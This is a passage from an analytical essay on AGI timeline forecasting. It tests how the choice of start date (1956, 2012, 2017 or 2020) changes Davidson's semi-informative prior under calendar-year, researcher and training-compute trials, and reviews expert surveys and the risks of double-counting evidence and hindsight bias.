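Large changes in the forecast come from changing both the start date and the first-trial probability. A forecaster who starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gets a 3.7% probability of AGI by 2040, while one who starts in 2012 with 1/50 gets 18%. Changing only the first forecaster's start date to 2012 would raise her probability to 4.3%, and changing only her first-trial probability to 1/50 would raise it to 11%. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the second forecaster's 18% to counting from AlexNet.

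Whether the first year of a new regime deserves a higher probability than the first year of AI research depends on why the forecaster started a new regime. One possible reason is that she now thinks AGI was impossible in the earlier years. In 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2056. If she still accepts that 25% but starts the new regime in 2012, she has to fit all of it into 44 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, that requires 44/(N + 43) = 0.25, so N is about 133. The same calculation gives about 118 for a 2017 start and 109 for a 2020 start.

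| Start date | First-trial probability that keeps 25% by 2056 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1/300 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 2012 | 1/133 | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 2017 | 1/118 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 2020 | 1/109 | 3.4% | 11% |

With this adjustment, the later dates roughly double or triple the forecast. Davidson does something similar when he compares models of research. He fixes the chance of success within the first hundred years and lets the timing of success vary.

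But it isn't obvious that she should keep the 25%. She could instead say that AGI research only became serious in 2012 and has a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century, which ends in 2112. That brings her back to 1/300 and 4.3%. The choice depends on whether her original 25% already allowed for decades of waiting for better computers. Davidson based his estimate partly on technologies that took decades of work. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for better tools, which slightly favours keeping the original 25%.

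A second possible reason is that a year of research now contains far more work than a year in the 1950s did. The isolated forecaster could know this from her bulletins, but it is cleaner to account for it by counting researchers or computation instead of years. If she does that and also raises the first-trial probability, she counts the same growth twice.

Davidson's historical comparisons limit how far she can raise the first-trial probability. A value of 1/10 means even odds of AGI within nine years of starting, and none of his comparisons supports that. His cap of 1/100 came from technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, so it applies most directly to a 2020 start. Davidson himself paired a late start with a new first-trial probability in the variant based on the brain's computation, but the new value was only about one and a half times his central one.

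### Fewer virtual successes, impossibility and several requirements

Using half a virtual success instead of one doubles the weight of each failure, so choosing a later start date, which discards earlier failures, makes a bigger difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, this halving lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 from 11% to 7% for a 1956 start, but only from 20% to 17% for a 2020 start.

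Allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster initially gives that possibility a weight of 20%, a value Davidson tests. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, seventy years without AGI raise the weight to 38%, while six years raise it only to 22%. Her probability of AGI by 2040 is then 6.5% if she starts counting in 1956 and 16% if she starts in 2020.

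Another of Davidson's variations has the opposite effect. AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good planning and good memory, and researchers are unlikely to complete all of them in the first few years. Davidson therefore gives each requirement its own unknown difficulty and multiplies the probabilities of meeting them. With two requirements and a 25% chance of AGI within a century, as 1/300 implies, the probability of AGI by 2040 is 4.7% with a 1956 start, 3.3% with 2012, 2.8% with 2017 and 2.5% with 2020. Later starts now give lower probabilities because they put 2040 in the early years of the effort, when success is least likely. With the more optimistic 1/50 in place of 1/300, all three recent dates give about 19%.

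This reversal assumes that none of the requirements had been met when the regime began. Someone who starts in 2020 could reply, plausibly, that researchers already had much of what they needed. But they would then be counting progress made before 2020 while ignoring the time it took.

### A test on the years 2021 to 2026

A forecaster could have used the same formula at the end of 2020. The table shows the probability of AGI by the end of 2026 that each combination would have given.

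| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 | Start in 2017 | Start in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 8% | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| 1/10 | 8% | 26% | 33% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 10% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

AGI didn't arrive, an outcome to which Laplace's rule gave a probability of 14% with a 2020 start and 92% with a 1956 start. Someone who considered the two starts equally credible at the end of 2020 should now favour the 1956 start by more than six to one.

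The test is much weaker evidence about the dates themselves. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the corresponding ratio is 1.07 to one, and with 1/300 it is almost even. The forecast that failed used a first-trial probability of 1/2 and had no record of failures to lower it. Six years without AGI would also have favoured a forecast that AGI was impossible, and every further year without it will again favour the lowest forecast.

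Even if AGI arrived between 2027 and 2030, the 2020 start would still have forecast it poorly. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule from that start gave only a 5.2% chance of AGI arriving in those four years, because it put most of the probability on earlier years. The chance was almost the same from 1956, at 4.9%, but it was 11% from 2017 and 13% from 2012, so the 2012 start would have forecast it best.

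The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 already include the six failures, so the test isn't a reason to lower them again. A forecaster can still use the test to decide how much to trust each version of the model.

### Counting researchers

Counting each calendar year as one trial assumes as much effort in 1957 as in 2026. A later start date raises the probability more if each trial is instead a 1% increase in total researcher-years. In Davidson's high case, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25% with researcher-year trials, but only from 9% to 12% with calendar-year trials.

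To find a first-trial probability for the new unit, he first estimates the research growth rate implicit in his calendar-year estimates. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI research grew at that rate, the two ways of counting would give the same forecast. His preferred figure for AI is about 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. His formula can therefore count a year of AI research as about two and a half years of trials in a typical field.

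With a 2012 start, that makes the 14 years of failure count as about 35, and the 14 years to 2040 count as another 35. At 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2040 is 35/(299 + 35 + 35), or 9.4%. His high case uses 1/100 and growth of 16%, which makes each year count as about three and a half ordinary years. The results below extend both cases to the later start dates, assuming growth continues at the same rate.

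| Start date | Central case, by 2030 | Central case, by 2040 | High case, by 2030 | High case, by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 12% |
| 2012 | 2.9% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 2017 | 3.0% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 27% |
| 2020 | 3.1% | 10% | 11% | 29% |

In the high case, moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 doubles the probability of AGI by 2040. Fast growth adds both past failures and future trials, and a late start removes most of those failures but keeps the future trials. Choosing among 2012, 2017 and 2020 still changes the probability by only about four percentage points.

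### Counting training compute

The calculations below use computation as a more concrete unit, counting one trial for each tenfold increase in the computation used by the largest training run so far. This is easier to follow than Davidson's 1% increases and makes little difference to the results, provided the first-trial probability is adjusted to match.

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is nine tenfold increases above AlexNet and about three above GPT-3. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes an independent comparison by Our World in Data that is consistent with the AlexNet figure. In that comparison, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times AlexNet's compute, or eight tenfold increases in eleven years.

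The count for 2017 depends on which model the forecaster starts from. The trials depend on the largest training run so far, and Google's translation system of 2016 had already used 6.6 × 10^21 operations. There have been only about five tenfold increases from that system to Grok 4, which puts 2017 closer to 2020 than to 2012. Counting from the larger of the two original transformers would give 7.3 increases and put 2017 fairly close to 2012, but that transformer was a small model for its time.

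Older estimates would have made the compute gap between 2017 and 2020 even smaller. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest system of 2017. That is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. Later revisions to the AlphaGo Zero figure mean the two are no longer so close.

For 1956, Davidson starts with the amount of computation that one dollar could buy. The price of computation then fell by eleven factors of ten up to 2020, and spending rose by nearly seven more, from one dollar to the roughly $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. Adding the three factors of ten since GPT-3 gives 21. The current record may be somewhat higher than Grok 4's, since Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest models of 2026, but this would add only 0.4 to each count.

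The first-trial probability takes three steps to convert:

1. At 1/300 per calendar year, there are even odds of AGI within 299 years. At 4.3% annual growth, total researcher-years would double about 18 times in that period.
2. Davidson estimates that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute. He bases this on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score 44-fold in seven years, during which total research roughly doubled.
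3. Eighteen doublings of research are therefore worth about 91 doublings of compute, or 27 tenfold increases. Even odds within 27 trials mean a first-trial probability of 1/28.

The second step uses a result of AI research, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to know. Davidson admits this and says he uses it only as a rough guide.

The number of future trials depends on how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Four more years at that rate add 2.8 trials. For a 2012 start, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 2.8/(28 + 9 + 2.8 − 1) = 2.8/38.8, or 7.2%.

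The same start date and an equivalent first-trial probability gave 1.3% with calendar years. The results differ because the conversion assumed 27 tenfold increases in 299 years, or one every eleven years. They now occur every seventeen months, so each year at the current pace counts as nearly eight years at the assumed pace.

The growth rate to 2030 is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that there will be enough energy, chips and data for the largest training runs to grow 125-fold by 2030. That is 2.1 tenfold increases. Using 2.1 instead of 2.8 lowers the forecast that uses a 2012 start date to 5.5%.

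### If compute growth slows around 2030

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year until 2040. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and fourteen more years at that rate would multiply them by about 40 million. Even if a leading training run today cost only as much as GPT-3 did, one in 2040 would cost $190 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

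Growth in training compute may well last until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, chips, data and energy could all support it, although a change in investor sentiment, regulation or a chip shortage could interrupt it. Other work points to an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and finds that this source could run out around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would need data centers to house them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first large cluster in 122 days, while sites several times larger usually take years.

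Chip production sets a further limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth factor of the largest training runs. AI companies can outpace production for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still increase their share. Once they have most of the supply, their growth must come mainly from new chips.

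The table compares three scenarios for compute growth in the 2030s. In the first, compute keeps growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. In the second, it grows by 0.4 a year, in line with current chip sales. In the third, spending stays flat and compute grows only because chips get cheaper, which adds 0.17 a year at the recent pace. All three assume that compute grows at its current rate until 2030 and that the first-trial probability is 1/28.

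| Start date | Tenfold increases so far | AGI by 2030 | By 2040, no slowdown | By 2040, growth matches chip sales | By 2040, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 21 | 5.5% | 17% | 12% | 8.6% |
| 2012 | 9 | 7.2% | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| 2017 | 5 | 8.0% | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| 2020 | 3 | 8.5% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

With flat spending, the forecasts for 2040 are about half what they would be without a slowdown. For someone who starts in 2012, the chance of AGI during the 2030s, if it hasn't arrived by 2030, falls from 15% to 4%. Most of her probability of AGI by 2040 then comes from the next four years. Moving the start from 2012 to 2020 adds two or three percentage points in any of the three cases, much less than the ten-point difference between the first and third cases.

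The flat-spending case is less extreme than it may look. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. That slowdown is close to the one in the third case but begins slightly earlier. Nesov projects a gentler slowdown, with a 15-fold increase from 2026 to 2028 and an 11-fold increase over the following three years.

A forecaster who counts calendar years would not adjust for slower compute growth, because she treats 2035 as one trial whether or not anyone can afford a larger model. Some evidence suggests that she should adjust. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of tasks that AI can complete and conclude that it grows in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability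 seven years later than extrapolating the simple trend would imply. They assume that AI will not speed up its own software development enough to make up for scarce compute, so they may overstate the delay.

These results also depend on the exchange rate between research and compute. If one doubling of compute is worth as much as one doubling of research, instead of a fifth as much, the first-trial probability rises from 1/28 to about 1/6.5. At that rate, even with flat spending in the 2030s, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 15% with a 1956 start, 24% with a 2012 start and 35% with a 2020 start. The start date matters again because, as under Laplace's rule, N is small compared with the number of failures that a later start removes.

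## Whether forecasters saw a new regime at the time

The case for a start date is stronger if informed people recognised a new regime at the time. Researchers, essayists and survey respondents left dated records of what they expected around 2012, 2017 and 2020. Praise for a new technique is weak evidence of such recognition, because someone who saw a new regime beginning would have moved their predicted date for AGI earlier, or at least said that AGI had become more likely.

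### After AlexNet

Deep learning reached the front page within about two months of the ImageNet contest. *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, records a *New York Times* story of 23 November 2012 headed "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs". By 2016 AI's revival was familiar. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* credited deep learning with helping AI catch up to its early promise after decades of disappointment.

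Forecasters hardly changed their expected dates for AGI in response. The best record is in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey of four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, just after AlexNet's win. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. That is an easier target than Davidson's AGI. The table gives the median answers.

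| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

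Participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to pursuing general intelligence directly, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and so strongly influenced the often-quoted overall median of 2040. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050.

Polls from before AlexNet gave similar dates. In January 2011, 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median answer of 2050 to nearly the same question. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 people gave a 50% chance to a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and the same chance to one doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. At another AGI conference in August 2011, nearly half of 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. The samples are small and the definitions vary, so a modest shift in forecasts could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have been visible.

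Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, allowing several answers. They found that 39.6% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, compared with 47.9% for cognitive science and 37.3% for faster hardware. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, so a few months after AlexNet, those who favoured neural networks did not expect human-level machines noticeably sooner than anyone else.

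One bold forecast from the period predated AlexNet. On 31 December 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a skewed distribution that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind published a system of roughly that kind, Gato, in 2022.

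Three years after the contest, Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines*, reviewed the evidence for the foundation that later published Davidson's report. He had followed the subject closely since 2011. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began, and he thought the field might have passed a tipping point in incentives around 2013. He nevertheless predicted with confidence that there would be no human-level AI within ten years, which proved correct. His 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, even though he had noticed the change in inputs that makes the best case for a start date of 2010 or 2012.

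Senior researchers were no more excited. In March 2016, 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence answered a poll about when superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI, would arrive. None expected it within ten years, and 7.5% expected it within ten to twenty-five.

### After the transformer

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) claimed a better translation system that was faster to train. It ended with plans to try attention on images, audio and video, and made no claim about general intelligence.

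Commentators at the time treated deep learning as the important break and AlexNet as its beginning. In a feature on Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, MIT Technology Review traced nearly every achievement of the previous decade of AI to his work. The psychologist Gary Marcus also dated the field's revival to 2012 in *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique he posted about half a year after the transformer paper. He argued that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. A sceptic could therefore accept that 2012 had changed the field without thinking that it had brought AGI much closer.

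Surveys from 2016 and 2019 allow a before-and-after comparison. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran the second and re-analysed the first by the same method in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Both surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The first had 352 respondents, and 296 people gave forecasts in the second. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them across both surveys.

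| Sample | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 7.1% | 22.0% | 2058 |
| 2019 survey | 5.0% | 18.1% | 2060 |
| The same 49 people, in 2016 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 2062 |
| The same 49 people, in 2019 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 2076 |

Neither shift is statistically significant, so the surveys don't show that researchers became more pessimistic. They do make it unlikely that researchers had become much more optimistic, especially since the new sample in 2019 was forecasting a milestone that is easier for machines to reach. Respondents in 2016 estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new sample estimated when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 49 repeat respondents answered the original question both times.

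By Davidson's formula, a forecaster who moved the start date from 1956 to 2017 at the end of 2019 would have raised the chance of AGI by 2040 from 5.5% to 6.5% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, or from 16% to 29% with 1/50. A survey of a few hundred people could easily have missed the first change but should have picked up one about as large as the second. The wording of the question also matters, because respondents asked for the year matching a given probability gave much earlier dates than those asked for the probability within a set number of years.

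The same researchers had changed their minds about narrower tasks. For 13 of 18 milestones, the 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample. The expected date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect transformer-based language models. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition became 29 years earlier. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey required somebody to have achieved the task publicly, while the 2016 survey asked only when it would be feasible.

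Respondents who gave early dates for the milestones did not tend to give early dates for human-level machines. Researchers seem to have noticed that language models were improving without treating this as evidence about when AGI would arrive.

### After GPT-3

At least one person said publicly in 2020 that the outlook had changed. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, published his first reaction to GPT-3 in a newsletter, *May 2020 News*, and expanded it into *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that GPT-3 supported an old and unpopular theory that general intelligence emerges when simple neural networks learn from varied experience at a large enough scale. Earlier large models had made him suspect that the gains from size were starting to shrink, but GPT-3 was larger than he had expected and still followed the predicted curve. He thought models a hundred to a thousand times larger were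 likely to follow, since even those would be cheap by the standards of government science.

Gwern has since revised the essay, so not every sentence shows what he thought in 2020. But he wrote the passage on GPT-3's reception soon after the announcement, because it describes another OpenAI release as "just weeks ago". In it, he complains that researchers showed remarkably little interest and that the announcement had sunk almost without a trace.

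Gwern gave no probability or date for AGI, and he presented GPT-3 as confirming older forecasts. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had projected from the falling price of computation that the first systems approaching human ability would become feasible in the 2020s. If they were right, the important date was when computers became powerful enough, and GPT-3 was a sign that they had. This is close to the argument for a start date based on compute. Gwern wrongly doubted that many organisations would change course or that an arms race would follow. In his May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that the scaling curves had still not bent.

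Hinton was also optimistic, telling an interviewer in November 2020 that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". Marcus disputed this in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and stood by his doubts in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy appeared in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. He used GPT-3 in his compute calculations, yet his central estimate gave most of the weight to a 1956 start date. This suggests only weakly that he saw no new regime, because his rules barred him from considering what GPT-3 could do.

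His colleague Holden Karnofsky had no such restriction. In August 2021 he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. His 2016 forecast also ran to 2036 and had the same lower limit of 10%. Because both forecasts give only a lower limit for 2036, they don't show whether his estimate rose between them.

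### When the dates moved

The surveys of AI specialists put the large shift after all three proposed start dates.

| Survey | Respondents | Year of even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Conference participants | 2050 | 39 |
| May 2013 | Most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | 2060 | 41 |
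| 2022 | Machine learning researchers | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The 2022 survey took place between June and August, two years after GPT-3, and had 738 respondents. By the surveyors' own method, the expected wait had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37, which is the drop of about eight years that *Timeline of AI timelines* describes. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date was only about two years earlier. In the re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, it was no earlier at all.

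In the survey a year later, the forecast date was twelve years earlier. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The surveys don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much came from millions of people trying one for the first time.

Prediction markets also shifted towards earlier dates after GPT-3, in the five years to 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had opened a question on the first "weakly general" AI system in January 2020, four months before GPT-3.

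Some individual forecasts from the past year or so give even earlier dates, including those of the company leaders who expect AGI within a few years. Legg's forecast has barely changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that by 2028 an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which is closer to Davidson's definition, three to six years later.

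Legg's consistency is weak evidence that a good forecaster didn't need to notice any of the three events. People are discussing his forecast now because it looks reasonable now, and some of the roughly 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI on record by 2018 would look good today by luck. Moravec's 1988 prediction that machines would reach human level by 2010 turned out to be wrong.

### Hidden at the time, or missed?

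The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2009 that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 blog post, he writes that almost everyone, including most AI experts, failed to predict the progress of neural networks from about 2012 onwards. Even in hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. The few who did foresee it, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, made other forecasts so precise that he couldn't believe they had a sound method.

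Several specialists replied to the post with similar accounts. The learning theorist Misha Belkin recalled that theory around 2010 suggested such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Ernie Davis, an AI researcher, wrote that he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or 2019. People who missed something have a reason to remember it as unforeseeable, but these recollections fit the surveys.

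Aaronson partly blames himself, because he demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and never from those who assumed that things would stay much the same. In 2014 it occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet ought to work far better than existing methods, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it. He changed his mind during the pandemic, after seeing the evidence, and went to work at OpenAI, while others told him that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

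Survey respondents may have been slow to change their forecasts simply because they were answering out of habit. Müller and Bostrom note that forecasts tend to put AI about 25 years away, regardless of when they are made. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no real idea choose a figure between 10 and 50 years because a shorter one seems rash and a longer one seems overconfident. By his reading of the record, the median forecast slipped by about a year for every year that passed up to 2015. If respondents were answering out of habit, flat survey results don't show that they had considered AlexNet or the transformer and decided that neither mattered.

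There is also some evidence that forecasters weren't slow at all. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be met by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. For the 2019 forecasts, the figures were 1.65 and one. Nobody had tested recent language models on several of the other milestones, so the true counts may be higher. Individual forecasts could be badly off. The 2016 sample expected AI to master a standard set of Atari games around 2033, but DeepMind announced in March 2020 that it had done so. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds the 2016 panel's foresight impressive but does not extend that praise to the 2022 survey.

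The two explanations suit different dates. In 2012 people could see that computer vision had changed and that money was arriving, but nobody had a sound way to infer a date for AGI from better image labelling. There was even less to see in 2017, because the transformer had shown strong results on only two language tasks. For both years, the idea of a new regime in the search for AGI looks like hindsight.

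It is more plausible that most forecasters were slow to recognize a new regime in 2020. OpenAI had published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results by the end of May that year, and Gwern drew his conclusions from them straight away. Most researchers' forecasts barely moved for two years, then jumped within a year. But calling these forecasters slow assumes that the later forecasts are better. A 2019 forecast of AGI in 2060 has not yet been proved wrong, and the jump in 2023 could turn out to be an overreaction to a popular product.

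## Whether choosing the date afterwards builds hindsight into the prior

Few people moved their forecasts for AGI when AlexNet, the transformer or GPT-3 appeared. The case for starting the count in 2012, 2017 or 2020 therefore depends heavily on what happened later, which invites the objection that it counts the same progress twice. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. The forecaster chose the start date because of the progress that followed it.
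2. The later date removes failures from the record and so raises the probability of AGI soon.
3. She then raises the probability again because of that same progress.
4. The progress therefore counts twice, and her forecast is too high.

Step 2 is arithmetic. Steps 1 and 3 describe what a particular person did, so the objection can apply to one forecaster but not to another who uses the same date. Someone who restarted the count in late 2012 because of AlexNet's ImageNet result, and then adjusted her forecast for what happened from 2013 onwards, would have used separate evidence for the start date and the adjustment. That defence is hard to make in 2026, because AlexNet looks like the start of an era mainly due to what followed it.

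### How much double use adds

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance within some period, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees progress that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply the odds by four, which makes them 4 to 9, or 31%. If she counts the same progress a second time, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%.

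In Davidson's model, changing the start date also multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether the forecast runs to 2030 or to 2040. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failures so far, the odds of success within m more trials are m to N + n − 1, and only N + n − 1 depends on the start date. The table applies his formula to the three dates that he did not test.

| First-trial probability | From 1956 to 2012 | From 1956 to 2017 | From 1956 to 2020 |
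|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| 1/50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1/300 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A forecaster who moves the start date to 2020 because of GPT-3 and uses Laplace's rule is in effect treating GPT-3 as evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is near as it is if AGI is far off. If she instead uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, she gives that evidence hardly any weight.

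The next table shows how the chance of AGI by 2040 changes if the progress is really worth a factor of four. The last column shows the error.

| First-trial probability | 1956 start, progress ignored | 1956 start, progress used once | 2020 start, no further change | 2020 start, progress used again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 16% | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| 1/50 | 11% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
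| 1/300 | 3.7% | 13% | 4.4% | 16% |

She can keep her date and correct the error by dividing her update for the progress by the factor that changing the date already contributed. With 1/50, moving to 2020 contributed a factor of 2.2, so she has only about 1.8 left to apply instead of the original four. With Laplace's rule, the move raised her forecast by far more than the progress justified, and she would have to lower it from 67% to 44%.

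### Selection and hindsight bias

Double use is easy to confuse with two other faults, and a forecaster can commit any of them without the others.

One way to build hindsight into the prior is to choose the most striking date from a long list. Suppose that nothing fundamental ever changed in AI research, but that each year had a 5% chance of looking like a turning point by luck. If the years are independent, the chance that at least one of seventy would look like a turning point is 97%, so a forecaster who searches the whole period will nearly always find one. In the simple model, every start date after 1956 raises the forecast, so the error is always in the same direction.

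People have forgotten some of the candidate start dates. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment began using an expert system, a program that applied hand-written rules, to configure customers' orders. Companies then spent heavily on such systems, and Japan launched a ten-year national programme in 1982. A forecaster in 1985 could naturally have said that a new era had begun in 1980, and Laplace's rule would then have given a 71% chance of AGI by 2000. Nobody now proposes 1980, because interest in expert systems had collapsed by the early 1990s.

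The other fault is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the four endings had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

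Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed it had happened put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, the figures were 21% and 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so trying to ignore what one knows is evidently not enough to remove the bias.

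Hindsight can distort a forecaster's choice of start date by affecting the judgement of whether earlier failures were informative. Someone who knows that neural networks eventually succeeded with more data and faster processors will find it obvious that the years before these were available were hopeless. *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) found that the bias shrank when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. A forecaster could try this by writing an imagined account of how deep learning stalled in 2014 after succeeding at image and speech recognition. Such an account is easy to write, since expert systems had a similar history.

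### Using the progress once

Defenders of a late date can reply that a prior can include evidence, and that Davidson's own prior already does. In a note to the copy of his report on Open Philanthropy's website, he says that "technically speaking the distribution is also a posterior", because it takes account of the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

This reply refutes the claim that choosing a start date afterwards is illegitimate in itself. Whether or not she calls the result a prior, a forecaster may start in 2012 because of what deep learning achieved, so long as she makes no further use of those achievements in the forecast.

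But she gives up the starting point Davidson wanted, one that people could adjust. In an appendix, he suggests lowering the near-term probability because today's systems still fall well short of AGI, or moving towards the dates in expert surveys. He also suggests taking account of his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computation needed, or of trends in economic growth.

A forecaster who chose her date because of deep learning can't apply all of these safely. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had seen the same progress she had, so moving towards their dates would count that progress twice. The economic evidence is less of a problem because it doesn't depend on what neural networks can do. Davidson points out that American income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt a sudden change, while some models of world output over much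 longer periods predict faster growth this century.

Using the same evidence twice can also make a forecast too low. Davidson considers someone in 2021 who is sure, from looking at current systems, that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2025. Her chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% because she has already counted those five years as failures. When they pass without AGI, she learns nothing new, so counting them again would repeat the enthusiast's mistake in the other direction.

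### What the choice of 1956 owes to later knowledge

Another reply is that everyone uses hindsight, including people who start in 1956. Davidson acknowledges that a sensible observer in 1956 might have seen AI as a new area of computer science, possibly a short-lived fad, rather than a serious field comparable to physics or biology. The isolated forecaster's confidence that serious scientists were pursuing AGI comes partly from knowing that the field lasted. Davidson also assumes she knows that most experts consider AGI feasible in principle, citing a 2017 survey.

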